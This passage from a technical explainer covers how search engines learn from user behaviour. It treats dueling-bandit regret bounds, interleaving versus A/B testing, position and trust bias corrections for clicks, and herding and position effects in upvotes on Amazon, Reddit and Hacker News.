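After $t$ comparisons, the margin of error on a win rate is $\sqrt{\ln(TK^2)/t}$, where $K$ is the number of functions and $T$ is the number of searches. With ten functions and 100,000 searches, a lead of 60% to 40% takes about 1,600 comparisons to confirm, and a lead of 80% to 20% takes about 180. A lead of 51% to 49% would take about 161,000, which is more than the number of searches. But choosing the wrong function when two are this close does little harm, because almost as many users prefer it as prefer the other.

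Step 4 drops functions on weak evidence, but Yue and colleagues show that a mistaken drop is no more likely than an error in an ordinary comparison. For a drop to be a mistake, the function must be better than the new incumbent and still have trailed the old one, while the new incumbent was beating the old one convincingly. The step also saves many searches. Without it, the algorithm may need about $K \ln K$ matches, since it goes through about $\ln K$ incumbents in the worst case and each may have to be matched against most of the others. With it, the expected number of matches grows only in proportion to $K$.

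Each match lasts at most about $\ln T/\varepsilon^2$ searches, where $\varepsilon$ is the best function's edge over the incumbent, and each of those searches adds regret of roughly $\varepsilon$. A match therefore costs about $\ln T/\varepsilon$, which is highest when the incumbent is the second-best function. Multiplying by the number of matches gives the bound

$$E[R_T] = O\!\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon_{1,2}} \ln T\right),$$

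where $\varepsilon_{1,2}$ is the best function's edge over the second best. Going from ten thousand searches to a hundred million only doubles $\ln T$. Yue and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

A knockout tournament can do far worse because it may pair two terrible functions that are almost equally bad. It would then need a huge number of searches to find out which is worse, and nearly every user in those searches would have preferred the best function. Interleaved Filter avoids this by comparing all the challengers at once and ending the round as soon as one clearly wins.

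### The assumptions, and what happens when preferences cycle

The bound requires that the functions have a true order from best to worst and that the win rates don't change over time. It also requires two conditions on any three functions $i$, $j$ and $k$, listed from best to worst. Strong stochastic transitivity means that the best beats the worst by at least the larger of the other two margins, $\varepsilon_{i,k} \ge \max(\varepsilon_{i,j}, \varepsilon_{j,k})$. The stochastic triangle inequality means that this margin is no larger than the sum of the other two, $\varepsilon_{i,k} \le \varepsilon_{i,j} + \varepsilon_{j,k}$.

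The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the margin is about 0.12 for each neighbouring pair and 0.23 for the outer pair, which is larger than either neighbouring margin but smaller than their sum, about 0.24. Real comparisons may not satisfy both conditions. Yue and Joachims's *Beat the Mean Bandit* (2011) relaxes strong transitivity and includes win rates from interleaving experiments with six retrieval functions.

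*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), a survey, describes a later algorithm called Winner Stays, whose expected weak regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how long it runs. The algorithm requires only that one option, known as a Condorcet winner, beats all the others. Weak regret is zero whenever one of the two options shown is the best, so it suits cases where a customer can ignore the worse offer. It suits interleaved search less well, because the user still has to read past the worse function's results.

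There may be no Condorcet winner, because a population's preferences can form a cycle even if no individual's do. Suppose function A beats B in 70% of searches, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. Whichever function the engine chooses, most users would prefer one of the others.

*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) proposes choosing a function at random for each search, with probabilities set so that no single function beats the mixture on average. The paper calls this mixture a von Neumann winner, after the mathematician whose theorem on two-player games guarantees that one always exists. In the example, the engine would use A for a quarter of searches, B for a quarter and C for half. Each of the three functions wins exactly half the time against this mixture. If a Condorcet winner exists, the mixture consists of that function alone.

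Two older rules would pick a single function. The Borda winner is the function with the best chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Here that is A, although 60% of users prefer C to A. The Copeland winner is the function that beats the most opponents, and here all three are tied with one win each. But if an engineer adds an exact copy of A, C beats two opponents and wins outright. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major drawback, because a large set of candidate functions may contain many duplicates. A von Neumann winner would split A's probability of one quarter between A and its copy.

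The choice of rule matters in practice. Dudík and colleagues simulated users comparing functions drawn from a set of 136, and found that a Condorcet winner became rapidly less likely as they included more functions. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (2015), the Copeland and Borda winners overlapped in only 51% of the win-rate tables. In more than a million simulated tables, no von Neumann winner mixed more than five functions, and the vast majority used one or three.

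An engine can learn such a mixture by running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other, with each copy choosing one side of every comparison. The guarantee is weaker than Interleaved Filter's, because regret can grow with $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $\ln T$. Going from ten thousand searches to a hundred million multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by a hundred. But the method doesn't require the functions to have a true order, and the best choice can depend on the query or the user.

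### Interleaving and A/B tests in industry

Companies use interleaving mainly because it is fast. DoorDash's *Experimentation with Interleaving Designs* lists figures from seven companies for how much more sensitive interleaving was than A/B testing. They include about 10 to 50 times at Etsy, 60 times at Amazon, 100 times at Netflix, and 100 to 500 times for DoorDash's own version. These are the companies' own figures, and they come from different products.

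*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) also compares the results of interleaving with those of A/B tests. Airbnb ran both on 29 changes and measured their effect on its main conversion metric. The two methods agreed on the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and interleaving was about 50 times faster. With only 29 changes, the margin of error on the 82% is about 14 percentage points. Some of the disagreements may come from noise in the A/B tests, because the sign of the measured effect is nearly random when a change has almost no effect.

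Interleaving is still used in the travel industry. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Expedia — Interleaving for Accelerated Testing* (2026), Expedia's lodging team credits each click and booking to the ranking that supplied the hotel, then picks a winning ranking for every search.

A win rate doesn't show how large an improvement is. Suppose the new ranking supplies the booked hotel in 52% of searches that end in a booking. It might have helped people who would have booked anyway find a slightly nicer hotel, which adds no bookings, or it might have persuaded people to book who would otherwise have left, which could be worth a great deal. The win rate is the same in both cases. An A/B test distinguishes them because each group sees only one ranking. *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems*, which reports 75 experiments in online shopping search, proposes ways to estimate the practical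 size of an effect from interleaving results and to rank several systems.

A bigger problem arises when the value of a list depends on its results as a set. A ranking might deliberately offer one cheap hotel, one mid-priced and one luxurious. Mixing it with another ranking breaks up that selection, so users never see it as designed. In one such case at Airbnb, interleaving showed a significant loss, while the A/B test showed no change in bookings. The mixing probably caused the loss.

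Results pages with blocks of news, images or videos raise a similar problem. If the engine adds one result at a time from each ranking, it can scatter images that belong side by side. Chuklin, Schuth and colleagues (2015) compare methods for such pages in *A Comparative Analysis of Interleaving Methods for Aggregated Search*. Carousels and AI-written summaries are even harder to combine. For example, it isn't obvious how to merge two summaries without writing a new one.

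Interleaving also measures effects that take months to appear poorly. If customers return more often because search has improved, a company can't tell which ranking was responsible, because every customer saw both. To measure loyalty, the company has to show each ranking to a separate group of customers for long enough to compare how often they return.

The clicks from an interleaved test are also hard to reuse. Experts' ratings of pages can help to score next year's ranking function, but clicks comparing A and B give little information about a new function C. Each new candidate must therefore be tested on live users, some of whom will see worse results if it is bad.

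## Correcting click counts for position and trust

An engineer who can estimate how strongly position affects clicks can correct for it in old logs and give each page an absolute score. The engineer can then use those logs to evaluate rankings that no user has seen, without running a new live test for each ranking function.

Suppose page A is always at rank 1, where every user sees it, and gets 30 clicks per 100 displays. Page B is always at rank 4, where about a quarter of users see it, and gets 12 clicks per 100 displays. Although A gets more clicks, B has the higher rate after dividing by the number of users who saw each page: about 12/25, or 0.48, against 30/100, or 0.30, for A.

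### The examination hypothesis

The correction relies on an assumption called the examination hypothesis:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{click if seen}).$$

Researchers usually call the second factor relevance, although users judge it from the abstract. Models that specify the two factors are called click models, and the two classic ones make different assumptions about what determines whether a user sees a result.

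In the position-based model, the chance that a user sees a result depends only on its rank. If $\theta_k$ is the chance that a user sees rank $k$, and $\gamma_{q,d}$ is the relevance of page $d$ to query $q$, the chance of a click is $\theta_k\gamma_{q,d}$. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks the first relevant result and leaves, so the chance of seeing a result depends on the results above it. If the top two pages have relevances of 0.5 and 0.4, a user reaches the third 30% of the time (0.5 × 0.6). If the top page had a relevance of 0.1 instead, the user would reach the third 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6).

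Neither model fits the eye-tracking evidence exactly. Students read further down when the list was worse, which the position-based model rules out, and often looked at the second result before clicking the first, which the cascade model rules out. The basic cascade model also allows only one click per search, though later versions allow several. *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Agarwal, Wang and colleagues, 2019) prefers the position-based model because a cascade model needs the relevance of every earlier result to work out what the user saw, and estimating relevance is as hard as learning the ranking function.

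### Inverse-propensity weighting

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned the correction into a way of training ranking functions. They divide each click by its propensity, the chance that the user saw the result. A click at rank 4 in the example counts as four clicks, because for every user who saw the page, three others didn't. If $c$ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, the average of $c/\theta_k$ is

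$$E\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\theta_k\,\gamma_{q,d}}{\theta_k} = \gamma_{q,d} .$$

The same trick can score a whole ranking that the engine has never shown. Suppose each page is either relevant to a user, $r(y)=1$, or not, $r(y)=0$, and users click every relevant page they see. Joachims and his co-authors score a ranking by adding up the ranks of its relevant pages, so lower is better. The log only shows the clicked pages, so they estimate the score as

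$$\hat\Delta = \sum_{y \text{ clicked}} \frac{\text{rank}(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}},$$

where $\text{rank}(y)$ is the page's place in the new ranking and $k(y)$ its place in the old one. A relevant page gets a click with probability $\theta_{k(y)}$, which cancels the denominator, so the expected value is

$$E[\hat\Delta] = \sum_y \theta_{k(y)}\,r(y)\,\frac{\text{rank}(y)}{\theta_{k(y)}} = \sum_y \text{rank}(y)\,r(y).$$

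Suppose a user's two relevant pages were at ranks 1 and 4, and a new ranking puts them at 3 and 1. The true score is 3 + 1 = 4. In three searches out of four, the user sees and clicks only the first page, and the estimate is 3. In the fourth, the user clicks both, and the estimate is 3 + 1/0.25 = 7. The average of the four estimates is 4, the true score. This works only if every relevant page has some chance of being seen, because a page that users never reach gets no clicks to weight.

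To train a ranking function, Joachims and his co-authors modified the Ranking SVM. For each click, the clicked page should score higher than every other candidate for that query, and they weight the slack by one over the click's propensity. A click on the top result now supports the existing order, which was impossible under "Click > Skip Above", and the larger weights on lower clicks make up for their rarity. The function therefore doesn't learn to reverse the list, even without artificial pairs or minimum weights. The method also works when no query occurs twice, as in a search of someone's own email, because it doesn't need an average click rate for each query and page.

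Careless clicks do no lasting harm if they are equally common at every rank. Suppose users click relevant pages they see with probability $\epsilon_+$ and irrelevant ones with a lower probability $\epsilon_-$. Careless clicks then add the same $\epsilon_-$ to every page's corrected rate. The ranks in any ordering of ten pages add up to 55, so this adds the same amount to every ranking's score and doesn't affect which one scores best.

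### Estimating the viewing rates

A small experiment can estimate the viewing rates, which a click log alone doesn't reveal. Before showing the results, the engine swaps the top page with the page at a randomly chosen rank. If the same pages get clicks on 40% of searches at rank 1 and 10% at rank 4, users see rank 4 a quarter as often as rank 1. These ratios are enough, because multiplying every rate by the same constant doesn't change which ranking scores best. After the experiment, the engine can learn from unaltered results pages.

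Search engines also vary a page's position in normal operation. A company running A/B tests may show the same page for the same query at rank 2 in one ranking and rank 5 in another. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) uses such differences to estimate the viewing rates. This avoids disrupting searches as swapping does, but the variation may not be random. If the engine moves a page up on days when more people want it, some of the extra clicks come from higher demand rather than the higher position.

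Small viewing rates make the corrected scores unstable. With 100 displays each, B's 0.48 has a standard error of 0.13 and A's 0.30 has one of 0.05, so the gap between them could easily be chance. With 1,000 displays each, the gap would be about four standard errors. At a rank that 1% of users see, every click counts as a hundred, and a few accidental taps can outweigh all the other clicks in the log. Engineers therefore often set a floor on the viewing rate. With a floor of 10%, a click at that rank counts as ten, which makes the score steadier but undervalues the page by a factor of ten.

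Collecting more clicks doesn't correct errors in the estimated viewing rates. If 40% of users see rank 4, rather than the assumed 25%, B's true rate is 0.30 and the two pages are equally good. In simulations, Joachims and his co-authors found that overestimating small viewing rates was tolerable, but underestimating them could be harmful.

When the viewing rates were accurate, the weighted method kept improving as the number of simulated clicks grew, and it approached the performance of a function trained on complete expert ratings. The same algorithm without weights hardly improved with more data, although it did better than the weighted method when there were few clicks.

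They also tested the method on a live search engine for scientific articles, using 21 days of clicks and a week of swaps. In interleaved comparisons, the weighted function beat the existing hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. It beat the unweighted function by 95 to 60, with 102 ties. Both wins are statistically significant, but the second is the better test of the correction because both functions were trained on the same clicks.

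### Why trust bias needs a different correction

Dividing by the viewing rate assumes that position stops mattering once the user has seen a result. If users trust the engine's top choices, they click irrelevant pages more often at rank 1 than at rank 4. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues model this by letting $\epsilon_+$ and $\epsilon_-$ vary with rank. If $\gamma$ is now the chance that the page is relevant to the user, the chance of a click becomes

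$$P(\text{click}) = \theta_k\left[\epsilon_k^+\gamma + \epsilon_k^-(1-\gamma)\right] = \alpha_k\gamma + \beta_k ,$$

where $\alpha_k = \theta_k(\epsilon_k^+ - \epsilon_k^-)$ and $\beta_k = \theta_k\epsilon_k^-$. So even a page that nobody wants gets clicks at a rate of $\beta_k$.

Suppose every user of a search engine sees the result at rank 1, and they click it 90% of the time when it is relevant to them and 30% of the time when it isn't. Half of users see the result at rank 4, and they click it 90% of the time when it is relevant and 10% of the time when it isn't. Nobody wants the page at rank 1, and 20% of users want the page at rank 4.

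| | Unwanted page, rank 1 | Page 20% want, rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Divided by viewing rate | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Bayes-IPS | 0.225 | 0.234 |
| Affine correction | 0 | 0.20 |

Simple weighting puts the unwanted page first, and no other choice of divisors would work for all pages. Unwanted pages have click rates of 0.30 at rank 1 and 0.05 at rank 4, so to give them the same score at both ranks, the divisor at rank 1 has to be six times the divisor at rank 4. But pages that everyone wants have click rates of 0.90 and 0.45, so for them the divisor at rank 1 has to be twice the divisor at rank 4.

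Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, proved this limitation in general and proposed the affine correction, which subtracts before it divides:

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{c - \beta_k}{\alpha_k}, \qquad E[\hat\gamma] = \frac{\alpha_k\gamma + \beta_k - \beta_k}{\alpha_k} = \gamma .$$

A display without a click now lowers the page's score by $\beta_k/\alpha_k$, so the engine has to record every display, not only the clicks. At rank 1 in the example, each unclicked display subtracts half a point, so a page scores above zero there only if it gets more clicks than trust alone would produce.

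The Bayes-IPS row in the table is an earlier method from Agarwal, Wang and colleagues. It multiplies each weighted click by $\epsilon_k^+/(\epsilon_k^+ + \epsilon_k^-)$, the chance that the clicked page was relevant if half of all pages are relevant. This gets the order right in the example, though narrowly, and it can't remove the bias completely because it is still a multiplication.

Trust is also harder to measure than viewing. Swapping results shows how the click rate changes with rank, but that rate depends on $\theta_k$, $\epsilon_k^+$ and $\epsilon_k^-$ together. Agarwal and colleagues instead fitted all three to logs from Gmail and Google Drive. Their algorithm alternates between estimating which results each user saw and found relevant, and updating the rates to fit those estimates. Users rarely skipped a relevant result they had seen, whatever its rank, but they clicked irrelevant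 results much more often near the top. Under the fitted model, users see lower results more often than the position-based model suggests, so those results get smaller, more stable weights.

In a live Gmail test with about 100 million queries for each method, Bayes-IPS increased the share of searches with a click by 0.33% relative to simple weighting based on random swaps. The gain was statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that modelling trust helped. A similarly fitted position-based model without trust gained 0.26%, with a margin of error of 0.40%, so the two methods could be equally good.

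### When relevance and position cannot be separated

Suppose a page always appears at rank 4 and gets clicks on 12% of searches. A quarter of users may see it and 48% of those like it, or half may see it and 24% of those like it. Both explanations predict the same click rate however many searches we record, so we can only tell them apart using a page that appears at more than one rank.

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much pages must move between ranks for clicks to determine their relevance. Its test uses a graph in which each rank is a dot, and a line joins two dots if some page has appeared at both ranks for the same query. Under the examination hypothesis, clicks determine the relevance of every page, up to a common scale factor, if and only if the lines connect all the dots into a single network. If an engine swaps pages between ranks 1 and 2 and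 between ranks 3 and 4, but never between the two pairs, a model could double the viewing rates at ranks 3 and 4, halve the relevance of every page there, and fit the clicks equally well. One page that moves between ranks 2 and 3 would remove this ambiguity, given enough displays.

Where a link is missing, Chen and colleagues suggest either swapping a page to create it or assuming that two ranks have the same viewing rate. The second option needs no new data but may introduce error. Their theorem also covers other influences on viewing, such as device type, and adding these can make the problem worse. In the extreme case, every display has a unique combination of influences. A model can then attribute each click rate entirely to how visible the page was and rate all pages as equally relevant, so it would predict clicks perfectly but could not be used to rank pages.

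Companies including Airbnb and Yandex use two-tower models, which make a similar separation with neural networks. One network, or tower, scores relevance from the features of the query and the page. The other scores visibility from the rank, the device and similar information. During training, the model adds the two scores and converts the sum into a click probability:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_k + s_{q,d})}} ,$$

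where $b_k$ is the visibility score and $s_{q,d}$ the relevance score. The engine then ranks pages by the relevance score alone.

Researchers had noticed that two-tower models got worse when they learned from the logs of better search engines. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) investigated why in *Unidentified and Confounded?*. They proved that a two-tower model doesn't need swaps if pages with similar features appear at different ranks, because the relevance tower has to give similar pages similar scores. A very good engine reduces this overlap by putting similar pages at similar ranks. Describing pages in more detail also reduces it.

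Lack of overlap was only part of the explanation. In simulations with a million searches, a model that matched users' behaviour recovered the viewing pattern exactly, even from a strong engine that never varied its results. A model with wrong assumptions about users made larger errors when the engine more consistently put the same pages in the same places. For example, when the engine had ranked pages with 136 features and the model had only 100 of them, the model attributed some of the missing features' effect to position. Some earlier simulations had built in this mistake by sorting pages by expert ratings that the features couldn't fully predict.

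Hager and his co-authors found that giving more weight to pages at unusual ranks reduced the extra error, but only if the engine had varied its results. They recommend randomizing some results and checking whether a model's mistakes are related to rank. Their advice involves a tradeoff, because a more flexible model with more features is less likely to be wrong about users but needs more overlap.

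Two papers examine how far the estimates can be trusted. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, note that existing methods give a single number for each viewing rate and relevance, with no indication of how uncertain it is. Their model gives a range of plausible values, which they treat as a rough guide because training could in theory shrink it to a point. Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, measure how much bias gets into the relevance scores and penalize it during training. The penalty improved rankings on standard benchmarks, but the measure depends on assumptions about how clicks arise.

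### The test on Baidu's search logs

Most of the evidence for these corrections comes from simulated clicks, which follow whatever model the researchers chose. In 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu released records of 1.2 billion real searches, along with expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) used this data to check an earlier finding that the corrections made little difference.

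Four ways of estimating the viewing rates gave similar results, and all showed a strong bias towards the top. Correcting for this bias consistently improved predictions of which results users would click. When the researchers scored the rankings against expert ratings for 6,985 queries, some corrections helped slightly and others made the rankings worse.

The researchers also trained six language models from scratch to rank pages. A pointwise model predicts whether each result gets clicked, separately from the others, while a listwise model uses the logit formula to predict which result on the page gets the click. They scored the rankings with DCG, which is higher when relevant pages are near the top. A random order scores about 6.7.

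| Training method | Pointwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Viewing rates learned with relevance | 7.46 | 7.80 |

Switching from separate predictions to comparisons within the page raised the score by 1.23 without any correction for position. Only one correction helped, and it raised the score by 0.21. Pointwise weighting predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model, but its ranking scored worse than a random order. In a separate comparison of smaller models, BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, beat every model trained on clicks.

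Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The models learned from top-ten results, but the experts also rated pages from much further down, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. The experts may also have wanted different results than the users did. The researchers doubt that the problem was an inability to separate relevance from position in the data, because the four estimates agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence if all four relied on the same non-random movements of pages, and the researchers acknowledge that the movements probably weren't random.

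The live tests on scientific articles and Gmail measured success by users' own clicks, so they don't contradict the Baidu result. A correction could help a search engine predict what its users will choose without making its rankings better match experts' judgments of relevance. Baidu's data can't show which matters more to users, and the Baidu result comes from only one search engine.

### What each approach assumes

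The "Click > Skip Above" rule assumes only that the user probably read the result they skipped. Correcting click counts requires a viewing rate for every rank and, if users click irrelevant pages more often near the top, an adjustment for trust. These numbers can go out of date. If a search engine adds an AI-written summary above its links, its operators have to measure the viewing rates again, though the skip rule also becomes less reliable on such a page.

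In return, corrected counts use clicks that the relative reading discards, and they can compare pages that never appeared together. FairPairs, a compromise between the two, needs no viewing rates but must alter the results for as long as it collects data.

The position-based model also assumes that the chance of a user clicking a page they have seen doesn't depend on the other results. The logit model contradicts this, because its click rates depend on the other results even when users read all of them. If page B got its 12 clicks in weak lists and page A got its 30 in strong ones, the corrected scores of 0.48 and 0.30 could put the two pages in the wrong order. Swapping pages within each list wouldn't reveal the mistake unless the engine also varied which pages appear together.

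## What an upvote shows

A vote looks like better evidence of quality than a click, because people can read a product review or an answer before voting on it, while a searcher clicks a page before reading it. Many websites use votes this way. Amazon asks customers whether each review was helpful, and Reddit ranks posts by their age and their score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. But voters also react to an item's place in the list and its current score, and some vote to change the order.

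### How a vote differs from a click

Many people vote on posts without reading them. *Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) recorded a year of activity by 309 Reddit users who had installed a browser extension. They voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of the time without first opening the link or the comments. Some may have read the article elsewhere, but most of these votes were probably based on a headline, much as a click is based on an abstract. Comments are different because their text appears beside the voting buttons. The same users cast more than four times as many votes on comments as on posts.

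People also choose whether to vote. For about half of the users in the study, votes made up less than 1% of their activity on the site. A missing vote is therefore hard to interpret, since the reader may have found the item mediocre, may not have noticed it, or may never vote on anything. Those who do vote tend to have stronger feelings. Suppose 100 people read each of two reviews. Ten love the first and vote for it, while the other 90 find it useless but don't vote. Sixty find the second useful, but only five vote for it. The first review gets ten votes and the second gets five, although six times as many people found the second one useful.

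Most sites display the current score and use it to order the list, so an early vote can affect later ones by changing the score readers see and the item's position. Voters who know this can also vote to change an item's rank, so an upvote may mean that the voter thinks the item is good or that it should be higher than it is.

### Votes that correct the ranking

Sipos, Ghosh and Joachims (2014), in *Was this review helpful to you?*, looked for the second kind of vote on Amazon, where customers answer the question in the title with "Yes" or "No". Their data consisted of daily snapshots of the reviews and votes for 595 products from October 2012 to March 2013. The snapshots show how the votes arrived as reviews moved up and down, not just the final totals.

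Reviews received more votes when they were misranked. The votes were more positive when a review was ranked lower than it deserved, and more negative when it was ranked higher. The researchers concluded that customers don't judge each review independently, and built a probabilistic model in which customers' decisions depend on the context.

A review that deserves third place might get "Yes" from 80% of voters if it is ranked tenth, because readers who get that far find it better than several reviews above it. The same review might get only 50% if it is ranked first, because readers who expected the best review are disappointed. Amazon asks voters to judge the review on its own, but their answers partly reflect how it compares with the reviews around it.

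A site that sorts reviews by their share of "Yes" votes would therefore compare votes cast in different contexts. The number of votes is misleading too, because people have little reason to vote on a review that is already ranked correctly. Corrective voting does help the ranking, since it concentrates votes on the reviews that most need to move.

The finding depends on how well the researchers estimated the place a review deserves, which nobody can observe. But other evidence also suggests that voters on Amazon compare a review with what surrounds it. *Beyond Exchangeability* (Lee, Jin and Mimno, 2016) cites an earlier study of pairs of reviews with nearly the same text but different star ratings, in which customers found the review closer to the average rating more helpful.

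### Votes that follow other votes

Herding, the influence of earlier, visible votes on later ones, can work against correction. It is hard to detect in ordinary records because a good comment attracts upvotes both early and late, even if voters ignore each other's votes. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) avoided this problem with an experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. New comments were randomly given a false upvote, a false downvote or no vote, so the three groups of comments had the same quality on average. According to MIT News, the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Users viewed them more than 10 million times and rated them more than 308,000 times, as reported in Live Science's *Why Positive Online Ratings Hold Surprising Sway*.

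A false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. The 32% is a relative increase, so if 5% of readers would otherwise have upvoted a comment, 6.6% would do so after the false vote. The effect varied with the topic and with whether the opinions came from friends or enemies.

False downvotes had no such lasting effect. Taylor explains in his summary, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, that some users followed the downvote and others corrected it, and that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. This only half resembles the behaviour on Amazon, because users of the news site corrected undeserved low scores but not undeserved high ones.

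A higher final rating could mean that the false vote changed readers' minds, or that it drew in more people who would have been positive anyway. False upvotes and false downvotes both brought out more voters, but Taylor reports little evidence that they attracted different kinds of people. The share of upvotes within the same groups of users did change, so opinion change explains at least part of the effect.

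Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit, with partly different results:

| | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Reddit: posts | Reddit: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| False upvote | final rating up 25% | up 11% | no clear increase |
| False downvote | no lasting effect | down 5% | down 37% |

One likely reason is that the two sites order comments differently. The site in the first experiment sorted them by time, so a false vote changed a comment's score but not its position. Reddit sorts by score, so a false downvote also moves a comment down, where fewer people will see it and can vote it back up.

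The Reddit result for comments should be treated with some caution. The program was supposed to choose each treatment equally often, but the data contain 35,704 comments with a false upvote, 31,830 with a false downvote and 28,952 with neither. Chance would almost never produce gaps this large in a sample of 96,486. Some comments may have dropped out of the data for reasons connected with the treatment, which would distort the comparison. The result for posts is more trustworthy because the three groups are nearly equal in size.

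Researchers who can't cast false votes have to separate the effects of score and position using existing records. This is difficult on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, because answers are sorted by score by default, so the two change together. In *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019) tried to separate them on three of the network's sites using instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects the suspected cause but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. For example, to measure how an author's reputation affects votes, they considered using the number of people who had viewed the questions the author answered earlier. A good answer to a popular question earns more reputation than an equally good answer to an obscure one, so some differences in reputation are unrelated to skill.

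By this method, ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and understated the influence of initial position by a factor of up to 1.9. We would expect the overstatement if regression counts the steady appeal of a good answer as herding. But the data can confirm only that an instrument is related to the suspected cause, and the method's other assumptions have to be supported by argument. If skilled authors choose popular questions, for instance, the number of views is no longer independent of their skill.

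### Early luck on Hacker News

A story's position can matter far more than one extra vote. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, found a natural experiment on Hacker News, a Reddit-like site for programmers that shows 30 stories per page. He selected stories that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of submission. The scores and ages of the other stories at that moment mostly determined whether such a story started on the first, second or third page.

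Stories that started on the first page reached a median score of 35, compared with 5 for those that started on the second and 4 for those on the third. Few people look past the first page, so most of the other stories never had a chance to collect votes. Stories with three early upvotes aren't necessarily equal in quality, but small differences are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

Stoddard then tried to estimate what score each story would have received if equally many people had seen it, without any sign of other people's votes. His records, taken every ten minutes for about two weeks, contained each story's position and new votes but not the number of people who saw it and didn't vote. He therefore borrowed the examination hypothesis from search and applied it to the rate at which votes arrive. If story $i$ is at position $j$, the number of votes in ten minutes follows a Poisson distribution,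 the standard model for counts of independent events, with the average

$$E[\text{votes}] = e^{p_j + q_i} = e^{p_j} \times e^{q_i} .$$

The first factor represents the attention a position gets, and the second the story's quality. The model can separate the two because some stories move between positions, just as some pages change rank in click data.

The full model also allows for the story's age and for the influence of its current score $S$:

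$$E[\text{votes}] = \exp\left(p_j + q_i + \beta_{\text{age}}\,\text{age} + \beta_{\text{score}} \ln S\right).$$

On Reddit, which has downvotes, Stoddard multiplied the estimated rate by the share of upvotes minus the share of downvotes.

### The MusicLab check

Stoddard had no independent measure of a news story's quality, so he first tested the method on songs. In the 2006 MusicLab experiment, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let visitors to a website listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. They randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine "worlds". Eight worlds listed the songs by number of downloads within that world and displayed the counts. The ninth listed them in random order and hid the counts, so downloads there measured how much people liked each song when they couldn't see what others had downloaded.

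A song could be a hit in one world and a flop in another. Better songs did better on average, but only the very best and very worst had fairly predictable results. According to a later analysis of the data that Stoddard describes, social influence affected which songs people chose to hear, but not how likely they were to download a song after hearing it. If so, the crowd mainly affected people's attention, not their judgment. In the comment experiment, a false upvote seems to have changed people's judgments too. This may be because people form firmer opinions by listening to a song than by glancing at a comment.

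Stoddard fitted his model to the eight influenced worlds and used it to predict downloads in the ninth. The predictions were consistently too low, but nearly proportional to the actual counts. The method can therefore recover relative quality from biased data, at least where the researchers' own software recorded every download and every position.

For news stories, he compared each story's estimated quality with its actual score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the stories were in the same order by both measures, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

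| Source | Rank correlation of quality and score |
|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.80 |
| r/todayilearned | 0.75 |
| r/videos | 0.63 |
| r/pics | 0.63 |
| r/news | 0.59 |
| MusicLab | 0.57 |
| r/worldnews | 0.54 |

Names that begin with "r/" are communities within Reddit. Five of the six news sources have a higher correlation than MusicLab. Stoddard found few mediocre stories among the most popular ones, and popularity was a better guide to quality than he had expected.

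These figures may be too favourable, because the quality estimates come from the same votes as the scores. The effects of score and position were also hard to separate in the model. On r/news and r/pics, the full version implied that positions 200 to 300 got more views than the top 50, so Stoddard left out the score term for those two subreddits. Their quality estimates could therefore include the effects of any herding.

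### The stories nobody saw

The correlations also leave out most of the stories. Users submitted about 5,000 to Hacker News during the study, but only about 1,500 reached the main ranking. The rest didn't get enough votes for the model to estimate anything. Corrected click counts have the same limit. The correlation among ranked stories could be high even if users regularly overlook excellent ones that never reach the ranking.

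Reposts give some idea of how often this happens. Stoddard cites a study by Eric Gilbert, who found that people had already posted more than half of Reddit's popular images at least once without success. Stoddard looked at YouTube videos that became popular on r/videos in 2012. Of those with more than a million YouTube views, only 59% succeeded the first time someone posted them there. A low score on a single post is therefore weak evidence against a video, though videos that are already popular get more chances because people post them more often.

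Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) later ran a more direct test in *GuessTheKarma*, using an online game that showed players two images from the same Reddit community, with titles but without scores. Players picked the image they preferred and guessed which had scored higher on Reddit. About 50 people judged each of 400 pairs.

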